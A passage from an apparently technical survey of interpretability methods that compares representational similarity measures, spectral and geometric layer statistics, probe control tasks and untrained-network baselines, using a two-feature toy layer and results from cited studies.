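| Measure | Score against s | Score against c | Changes that never affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | Shifts, any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 | The same, if the first step keeps the same directions |
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.87 | Shifts, rotations, reflections, even scaling |
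| RSA, cosine without centring | 0.58 | 1.00 | The same as for Spearman RSA |
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 | The same as for Spearman RSA |

Kornblith and colleagues also consider mutual information useless for comparing layers, since no reversible map changes it, linear or otherwise.

### How many directions a layer fills

Several measures of a single layer start from the variances λᵢ of its principal components. Dividing each λᵢ by the total variance gives shares pᵢ that sum to 1. The spectral entropy of the layer is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variance. Its exponential, the effective rank, equals m when m directions share the variance equally, so it behaves like a count of directions. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², also equals m in that case.

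The toy layer has variances of 1 and 9, so the shares are 0.1 and 0.9.

- The spectral entropy, using natural logarithms, is −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) ≈ 0.33, which gives an effective rank of e^0.33 ≈ 1.4.
- The participation ratio is (1 + 9)² / (1² + 9²) = 100/82 ≈ 1.2.

Both measures belong to a family of entropies that Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, apply to Gram matrices:

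S_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, S_α becomes the spectral entropy, and at α = 2 its exponential is the participation ratio. A higher α gives the largest shares more influence. The effective rank and the participation ratio are close in the toy layer, but they can differ greatly in a wide one. Suppose one direction of a 4,096-dimensional layer has half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The effective rank is then 128, and the participation ratio is 4.

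Definitions also vary, so a reported effective rank means little without its formula. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computes effective rank from variances, as above, but then divides both measures by the number of components, which would turn the toy layer's 1.4 and 1.2 into 0.69 and 0.61. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called RankMe, which takes shares of the singular values instead. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the toy layer's shares become 1/4 and 3/4, and its effective rank becomes 1.75.

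None of these numbers shows which variables the directions represent. A layer with activation (3s, c) has the same effective rank and participation ratio as the toy layer, even though s, the variable the model uses, now accounts for most of the variance.

### Intrinsic dimension

Spectral measures count the straight directions in which points vary, and a curved surface can extend along many of them. Points scattered at random around a circle have a participation ratio of about 2, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point. Intrinsic dimension is meant to capture this smaller count, which is 1 for the circle.

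The TwoNN estimator, which Wang and colleagues use, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a small patch of a d-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r of any point grows as r^d. In high dimensions most of the neighbours are therefore near the edge of the patch, and the second-nearest is hardly further away than the nearest. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows the law

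P(μ > x) = x^(−d), for x ≥ 1.

The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimator fits d to the observed ratios. In the toy layer, every ratio is 6/2 = 3, so the most likely d is 1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91. This estimate is meaningless because the layer's four isolated corners aren't spread over any surface.

Stretching a surface smoothly doesn't change its true dimension, so in principle this measure doesn't depend on variance. But it has a weakness similar to that of ideal probes. If every layer were a smooth, reversible function of the one before, the network's full state would have the same true dimension at every layer. (A single token's vector can still gain dimensions, because a transformer brings in information from other tokens.) With a limited sample, directions in which the surface is much thinner than the gaps between neighbouring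 points hardly affect the estimate. So the estimate may change from layer to layer because the network has stretched or squeezed directions, without creating or destroying any.

### The path through successive tokens

The measures so far would give the same result if the rows of X were in a different order. Curvature depends on the order. For a text of T tokens, take the layer's activations z₁, …, z_T as points along a path, with steps vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ. The curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps:

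C = (1/(T − 2)) Σₖ arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖))

A straight path has a curvature of 0°, and one that keeps doubling back on itself has a curvature of 180°. If the path in the toy layer goes from (1, 3) to (1, −3) and then to (−1, −3), it turns 90°. Skean and colleagues interpret high curvature as a sign of features local to each token, and low curvature as a sign of features that hold over longer stretches of text.

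If successive activations are unrelated, with equal length and random directions in a space of many dimensions, the angle between consecutive steps is close to 120°. It exceeds 90° because each point is the end of one step and the start of the next, so the two steps point in partly opposite directions. A curvature of 100° is below this baseline and would therefore be evidence of some smoothness. Curvature also depends on variance, since a few high-variance directions can determine nearly all of the angles.

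### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several similarity scores measure decoding, averaged over many possible targets, even though nobody trains a probe to compute them.

Let z be a list of target values, one for each of n inputs, and consider a linear readout Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w to maximise

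(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards a readout that lines up with the target, and the second penalises it through a matrix G. The best weights are w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the readout is Kz, where K = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. The same procedure for a second layer Y gives a matrix L and the readout Lz. The inner product of the two readouts, zᵀKLz, measures how well they match for this target. Its average over suitable targets is the trace of KL. Normalising this average by the corresponding averages for each layer compared with itself gives a similarity score.

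The choice of G determines which score comes out. With C for the covariance matrix of the activations and I for the identity matrix, these are the readouts from the toy layer:

| Penalty G | Resulting measure | Readout when the target is s | Readout when the target is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Linear CKA | s | 9c |
| C + I | GULP, a distance based on ridge regression | 0.5s | 0.9c |
| C | CCA (average squared correlation) | s | c |

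The first row shows why CKA favours c. CKA's penalty applies only to the size of the weights, so the readout can overshoot, and a direction with nine times the variance gives a readout nine times as large. CCA penalises the size of the readout, which removes this effect. Ridge regression, a standard way to train a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, falls in between. Much of the difference between the CCA and CKA results for the toy layer therefore comes from how heavily each penalises large weights, a choice that anyone who trains a linear probe also has to make.

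The result requires centred activations and linear readouts that are fitted by the objective above and compared on the same inputs used to fit them. It covers regressions, and Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers for future work. The strongest condition is that the targets' values must have unit variance and be uncorrelated between inputs. Giving every input an independent random number would satisfy this condition, but real properties don't, since two photographs of cats should both have a high value for "cat". The average is therefore closer to Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses arbitrary labels, than to any task a network was trained for.

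An average can also hide complete disagreement about one property. The toy layer and a layer containing only c have a CKA of 0.99, but for the target s, the first layer's readout is s and the second's is zero everywhere. Harvey and colleagues suggest also looking at the best and worst cases, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(KL + LK). The full distance matrix contains more information than any single score. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a linear decoder reveals one projection of the geometry, while the full distance matrix captures the information available in any linear projection, as long as the noise is equal in all directions.

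The link to decoding is weaker for Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two clouds after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. Harvey and colleagues show that, with matching normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that readouts agree on average. Agreement between average readouts guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the difference K − L has a low participation ratio. If K − L consists of many small differences spread over many directions, the Procrustes distance can be large even when the average readouts are close.

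So these measures still depend on decoding, though not on any particular label. Instead of a property chosen by the researcher, they use a penalty and a distribution of targets. In practice, their results can agree closely with those of probes. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and linear probe accuracy levelled off less than halfway through the network.

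Intrinsic dimension and curvature are also called geometry, but Harvey and colleagues' theorem doesn't give them such an interpretation. The theorem also uses the best readout for each target, whereas Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, use random projections that they never train. They measure the share of a layer's variance that aligns with a target, which is what such projections pick up on average. They found that the information a fitted linear probe can recover and the information accessible to fixed projections can change differently during training.

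### Too few inputs, too many dimensions

Memorisation is also a problem for similarity scores, because they average over arbitrary targets. When layers have many more dimensions than there are inputs, a linear readout can reproduce almost any target from almost any layer, so the readouts from two unrelated layers agree.

In terms of CKA, random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. Their Gram matrix is therefore close to a multiple of the identity, with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two such matrices point in almost the same direction whatever the data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated random matrices with N inputs and widths P₁ and P₂, which simplifies to

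CKA ≈ √(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1)).

For two unrelated layers of width 4,096, the formula gives a raw CKA of 0.89 with 500 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. It assumes equal variance in every direction, but the variance of real activations is concentrated in fewer directions. For normally distributed data, the participation ratio replaces the width in the formula, so two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 50 would score only about 0.09 on 500 inputs. Because the inflation depends on the participation ratio, a trend in raw CKA across layers may partly be a trend in their participation ratios.

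The usual correction sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, which removes the comparisons of each input with itself, and adjusts the centring to match. If K̃ and H̃ are the uncentred Gram matrices with zero diagonals, and **1** is a column of ones, the numerator of CKA becomes

[tr(K̃H̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀH̃**1**) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK̃H̃**1**) / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3)).

The same expression replaces the terms in the denominator, where each matrix is paired with itself. The corrected score ranges from −1 to 1 and stays near zero for unrelated random data.

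Murphy and colleagues tested both versions of CKA by comparing brain recordings from people looking at photographs with the layers of two image classifiers. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs. Uncorrected CKA rose through the layers of both classifiers even when the recordings were shuffled, so the rise alone is not evidence about the brain. Corrected CKA was zero for shuffled recordings. For unshuffled recordings, it was slightly positive with fMRI and showed no alignment with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. Shuffling is an easy check that would expose the same problem in a comparison between two language models.

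Even corrected CKA isn't unbiased, since a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They also describe a second source of inflation, which arises when the recorded neurons are only a sample from a larger population. Comparing a layer with itself then pairs each neuron with itself, which adds a spuriously large term. This matters most for brain recordings, because researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial layer.

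Xiong and colleagues study the squared distance between two centred Gram matrices, scaled by the number of neurons and averaged over pairs of inputs. It involves no division by an estimated quantity, and leaving out both kinds of self-comparison makes its estimate unbiased. Define

ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

for M inputs and N_X and N_Y sampled neurons. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times (D²ε + ε²), where D is the true distance. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs themselves have, so comparing responses to natural images needn't require an astronomical number of images. But the three terms of ε add up, so with only 100 inputs, recording thousands more neurons hardly improves the bound. The distance also lacks CKA's normalisation, and doubling all the activations in one of the layers will generally change it.

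## Controlled experiments where the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance what a layer of an ordinary trained network represents, so it is hard to tell when a method is wrong. Some researchers therefore design experiments in which they know the right answer. For example, they train a probe on labels that the network can't have learned, or they train a network on data in which a property doesn't help with the task and check whether a probe finds the property anyway.

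### Labels that the network can't have learned

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. The paper's control task for parts of speech gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying which word an activation belongs to and memorising that word's tag. It can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data.

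A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers, using 39,832 English sentences.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions of the activation | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
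| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on real tags could easily come from memorising words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it lowered this probe's selectivity slightly, to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags.

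The larger probe made some mistakes that the linear probe mostly avoided. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them itself. If so, the distinction came from the probe, not ELMo.

The choice of probe is less clear on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, the correct answer was the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last, with one of these rules assigned at random to each vocabulary item. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which is linear in each of the two words' activations, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. But multilayer probes could beat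 the bilinear probe on the real task even after Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity. ELMo may therefore hold some grammatical information in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract, and choosing the most selective probe would miss it.

Selectivity has become a standard check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes by giving each unique word in its dataset a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the probe didn't get its score by memorising words, but selectivity can't show that the network uses the property. In the toy layer (s, 3c), s and c are yes-or-no properties with even odds, so they share a control task. A linear probe recovers both perfectly,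 so their selectivity is equal, even though the model doesn't use c.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is then to look up the tag of each familiar word and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar ones. How well a probe learns to do this may reveal little about how it handles real grammar.

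### Untrained networks as a baseline

A control task tests a probe on the same network with different labels. Researchers can also use the original labels with an untrained network of the same architecture. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, training wasn't necessary to make the property decodable.

Hewitt and Liang used both controls together. They used a linear probe to compare ELMo's two context layers with untrained context layers that received the same trained word vectors from ELMo.

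| Layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first context layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second context layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

By accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better than untrained layers that mix the word vectors randomly. But words are also harder to identify from the second layer, since the probe's accuracy on random tags is more than 10 points lower there than on the untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on the second layer must rely less on the word itself and more on something that ELMo learned. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their abilities, whereas Alain and Bengio compare them to thermometers.

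This doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is higher for the second layer, but the code lengths Voita and Titov measured are shorter for the first. The two measures disagree because the first layer makes parts of speech easier to learn, perhaps partly by making words easier to identify. Whether that makes it the better layer depends on what the researcher wants to know.

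The table also shows that accuracy on random tags depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection and reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially with all three probing methods when an untrained model replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, it was highest on the untrained layers, probably because those layers still received trained word vectors. A selectivity score therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, so comparing the scores of two probes is safest when both use the same layer.

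The amount of training data for the probe matters too. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that a probe could predict parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. The trained network gave clearly higher accuracy only after they reduced the probe's training set. With enough examples, a probe can apparently make up for much of what the untrained network lacks.

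### A property made useless on purpose

Checks for memorisation and comparisons with untrained networks don't cover the case in which a property is in the activations but the model doesn't need it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of pairs from the full dataset.

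They then trained a probe with 200 hidden units to predict tense from each network's sentence vectors, using other sentences in both tenses. The verbs in the probe's test set didn't appear in its training set, so memorising verbs couldn't help. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the results for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running vector along, when the sentence vector was its last state:

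| Training data for the network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property varies | 80.4% | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| Property never varies | 78.4% | 78.9% | 72.8% |

Ravichander and colleagues tested four network designs and found that holding a property constant never reduced the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Much of the decodable information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the recurrent network started with random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0%. A researcher who probed only the finished network might have attributed all of this information to training on the sentence task. Even with random word vectors, the probe stayed above chance, and its accuracy was similar whether tense had varied in training (63.9%) or not (62.9%).

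Some variation in tense probably remained in the training data, because Ravichander and colleagues identified tense with a parser, and their labels matched those of the probing benchmark only 89% of the time. This seems unlikely to explain such small differences, but they also ran a test with artificial strings, which avoids the problem.

In this test, a network receives two strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and must say whether they begin with the same letter. The researchers then insert the letter c somewhere after the first letter of some strings and later probe for its presence. They built four datasets of 20,000 training pairs each, which differ in where c appears:

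- In a random half of the strings, so it is pure noise.
- In first strings that begin with a, which says nothing by itself about the right answer.
- In any string that begins with a, which gives a partial clue.
- In both strings whenever the right answer is "yes", which gives the answer away.

The probe detected c well above chance in all four cases, including the one in which c was noise.

Networks with between 10 and 600 hidden units did the main task about equally well, but c was less decodable from the smaller ones. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a network with little capacity may keep what the task needs and lose other information. If the same holds for modern language models, which have far more capacity, their activations should contain a lot of incidental information. The study didn't test transformers, but their residual stream also makes it easy for information to persist.

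Probe size did not explain the result. The researchers tried probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units. All of the probes beat chance, and larger ones weren't reliably more accurate. The test also has no list of words for a probe to memorise. The information about c is in the activations, so restricting the probe doesn't solve the problem.

This doesn't mean that training taught the network to store c. A recurrent network updates its vector after every letter, so each letter probably leaves some trace unless training removes it, and nothing in the task rewards removing c. Ravichander and colleagues think that failing to decode a property can be more informative than succeeding, which is fair as long as the probe suits the format of the information.

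### Do similarity scores respond to the right changes?

Similarity scores need a different kind of test, since they don't test for a particular property that could be present or absent. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two standards from statistics. A good score should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a layer can do, and specific, meaning it doesn't respond much to changes that don't.

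The specificity test compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. One measure, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity. It placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. That seems wrong, since models trained from different starting weights behave very similarly on familiar data. CKA did much better and could tell layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10. The Procrustes distance performed between the two.

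To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from what was left. They counted a measure as detecting the deletion once its distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded its usual distance between models with different starting weights.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
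|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because the largest singular values dominate it, which is also why it gives the toy layer a score of only 0.11 against s. When two layers have the same principal directions and differ only in their singular values, CKA depends on the squares of those values, while the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between them. Deleting s from the toy layer removes everything the model uses, but the CKA distance (1 minus CKA) between the original and altered layers is only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared Procrustes distance, with both layers scaled to the same overall size, is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is still small but about eight times as large relative to its scale.

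Ding and colleagues then tested how well each measure tracked differences in behaviour across larger sets of models. They took the best-performing layer or model as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between the others' distance from it and how much their accuracy differed from its accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger distances always went with larger differences in accuracy.

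| What varied between the BERT models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Linear probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Linear probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Model on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds for both stages of training | Model on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
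| Random seeds for both stages of training | Model on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first two rows use probe accuracy as the standard, so they show only how well geometry tracks decodability. The other rows use the whole model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, and their correlations are much weaker. In the third row, all three measures detected some differences in behaviour on the misleading pairs, even though the researchers had recorded the activations on ordinary ones. In the last row, no measure was much better than chance. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three, but similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

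The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes another experiment, in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. Procrustes and CKA tracked the changes in behaviour better than CCA measures. CKA's weakness therefore depends on the kind of damage. Deleting the smallest principal components is the hardest case for CKA because it puts most of its weight on the largest ones.

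### Changing CKA without changing the output

A score can also change a great deal when nothing important has. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered what happens when some of a layer's points move together in one direction. Let S be the set of points that stay where they are, and let ρ be their share of the total, with ρ at most 1/2. As the others move further and further away, the linear CKA between the old and new activations approaches

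(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²) × √(participation ratio),

where x is a centred activation and the participation ratio is that of the original layer. The limit doesn't depend on the direction of the move. If the next layer has no weights in that direction, it never registers the change.

For example, we can add a third coordinate, with all outgoing weights zero, to the toy layer and move every point with s = −1 far along it. Half the points stay, so the first factor is 1. The mean of the points that stay is (1, 0), the average squared length is 10, and the participation ratio is 100/82. CKA therefore falls from 1 towards (1/10) × √(100/82) ≈ 0.11, although the model's output doesn't change. Moving the points with c = −1 instead also leaves the output unchanged, but the limit is 0.99.

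Davari and colleagues took activations from the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved one group away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped almost to zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activation of just one of the 10,000 images could also lower CKA, but only if it moved very far.

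They then trained networks to produce patterns of CKA scores that they had chosen. Researchers often show the CKA between every pair of layers as a square map and draw conclusions about the network from the map's pattern. The team started with a classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to match a chosen map while preserving its outputs. One version made all the layers look very similar, with an accuracy of 85.5%, and another made them look as different as possible, with 85.4%. Other versions had maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the version with similar layers, the extra training had moved part of one class away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

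High CKA can also mislead. The early layers of a normally trained classifier had high CKA with those of both an untrained network and a network that had memorised random labels. But the layers' filters looked completely different, and linear probes confirmed that the layers weren't equally useful.

Ordinary training doesn't aim to produce a particular CKA map, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. Their results prove that CKA isn't tied to a network's function, but they don't prove that every published CKA map is wrong. Something similar does happen without manipulation, though. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that a few dominant data points caused the large blocks of similar layers in the CKA maps of wide and deep networks. It would be sensible to check whether a result holds after removing the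 most extreme inputs.

### A benchmark of 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on models for graphs, language and images, and found none that passed all six of its tests. Two tests check whether distances between models match differences in their accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained on different data, such as correct labels and random ones. The last checks whether a measure rates layers as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

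Averaged over all the tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, a little-used score of how much an input's nearest neighbours overlap between two layers. Small changes to a measure also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. Both were tested on separating BERT models trained for sentiment by how many of their training labels were random. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86.

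Shortcuts provide the most relevant test of whether a layer's geometry reflects what the model uses. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial feature, the shortcut, to training data so that it always, sometimes or never revealed the correct label. Models trained on these datasets should rely on the shortcut to different degrees. The researchers then recorded activations on test data with random shortcuts and checked whether each measure could distinguish the groups of models.

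CKA and RSA both scored 1.00 on one image classifier and on one graph model. On BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and RSA 0.47, and the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64. Geometric measures can therefore sometimes detect that two models rely on different features, but those that work on image classifiers may not work as well on language models. The benchmark covers only the last hidden layer, where activations are most directly linked to the output, except in the test that compares layers within a network.

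### Equally important features, unequal variance

In the toy layer, the size of c was an arbitrary choice. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann show that ordinary training produces similar imbalances, even between features that matter equally (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). They trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The features were statistically independent, and the network learned both perfectly, with a separate output for each.

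The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature by reversing the usual probe: they predicted the activations from the feature and recorded the share of variance explained. The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network only copied one entry of its input.

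A linear probe would have done better here. The network's outputs are linear readouts of this layer, so both features must be linearly decodable from it. Ravichander and colleagues' probes found a property that the network didn't need. In this experiment, looking only at the largest components misses a feature that the network uses and needs.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part came from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network might represent pieces of the calculation instead of the final answer, so Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance due to any combination of the four relevant entries.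 With this broader measure, the gap remained large when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared, and sometimes slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard feature first.

Features also took up more variance when they were common in the training data or, in transformers, when the model had to report them earlier in its output. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed these biases, but a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), notes that other researchers have seen similar ones in larger models with more natural data. Variance therefore depends partly on how a network learned, so a comparison based on CKA or RSA may mostly reflect the features that were easy or came early.

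The easy feature could be linearly decoded with at least 98% accuracy even from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. A probe for that feature would show almost no benefit from training, although the trained network plainly uses it. So a feature can be important to a trained network even if a probe decodes it no better there than in an untrained one.

### Probes that never train

When a trained probe's score rises during the network's training, it can be hard to tell whether the property has become more prominent or only easier for a fitted probe to pick out. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk avoid fitting by using random directions, which they call passive probes and hold fixed while the network trains. In the toy layer, the squared correlation of a passive probe's output would average 0.25 with s and 0.75 with c, whereas a trained linear probe reaches 1 for both.

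They followed 256 of these directions through the training of three kinds of image model. They looked for how difficult each example would be, measured by the finished model's error on it. They also trained a new linear probe for the same property at each stage. The table gives the squared correlation between each kind of probe and the eventual error, before and after the network's training.

| Task | Fixed random directions | Newly trained linear probe |
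|---|---|---|
| Estimating the angles of surfaces | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 |
| Classifying images | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.011 → 0.189 |
| Filling in missing parts of images | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.062 → 0.201 |

In the classifier, difficulty became much easier to decode with a trained probe but no easier to detect along a random direction. These results can both be correct, because a decodable property may still account for very little of the layer's variation. A researcher using only fixed directions would have missed nearly all of the change.

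A stricter version of the experiment bears on whether the model uses the information found in a layer. The layer feeds into a final matrix W, which produces the model's prediction. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk removed from each random direction any component that affects W's output, so that changes along what remained could not alter the trained model's prediction. During training on the task of filling in images, the share of variation in difficulty that one such direction could predict on new examples rose from about 0.1% to 1.0%. For surface angles, it rose from 1.7% to 5.2%. These shares are small, but they grew in directions that the final step ignores, so beating a random-network baseline does not prove that the model uses the information either.

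### Reconstructing what a layer received

Another way to avoid choosing a property is to try to recover a layer's entire input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* for image classifiers whose layers each process small patches of the previous layer's output. For every layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the input patches from the layer's output. The right answer is known exactly because it is the layer's own input. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces on new images.

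Spiridonov and colleagues found that in seven of their nine main networks, recoverability fell from nearly 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that process a single position at a time. Most of the loss came from squeezing inputs that varied in many directions into too few outputs, which also happens with random weights. To test whether the networks had learned to discard irrelevant detail, the researchers replaced one layer's weights at a time with random ones and gave that layer the same patches. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less than the random ones in 10 of 13 models, but the difference ranged only from −0.10 to +0.04.

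The same control changed the interpretation of another result. In the last layer of the VGG16 network, recoverability was 0.98 after training to sort images into 10 classes and 0.75 after training with 100 classes. But averaged over all layers, the gap between the two versions was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The difference therefore came from the layers' inputs rather than their weights.

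A near-zero difference from random weights can also result from real effects that cancel out. The team copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones. In ResNet-50, copying the directions that the trained weights respond to raised recoverability by 0.035. Copying how strongly they respond along each direction lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often each unit is active lowered it by 0.022. The fully trained weights differed from random ones by only −0.003. Effects smaller than about 0.01 are within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder. Larger decoders kept recovering more from layers that compress their input heavily, so the scores are lower bounds.

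Recoverability also has this bias towards variance. A layer that received the toy activation (s, 3c) and passed on only s would have a recoverability of 0.1, even though it kept everything the model uses. Its recoverability would be 0.9 if it instead passed on only c, which the model doesn't use.

Probes and variance-based measures can both highlight information that the network doesn't use. A probe's weights are trained separately from the network's, so they can amplify a faint signal that the rest of the network doesn't use. A variance-based measure has no weights trained for the property, but it gives more weight to large features, and a feature may be large because it was easy, common or learned early. The size of a signal doesn't determine its effect on the output, because the network's later weights can amplify or suppress it. Better baselines can't remove this ambiguity if the measurement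 leaves out those later weights.

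## Intervention experiments on whether the model uses what was found

To test whether a model uses some information, a researcher can change that information in the activations, run the later layers as usual and see whether the output changes. Unlike probes and geometric measures, this test takes the later layers' weights into account. However, it is hard to change the target information without changing other information in the activations too.

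### Amnesic probing

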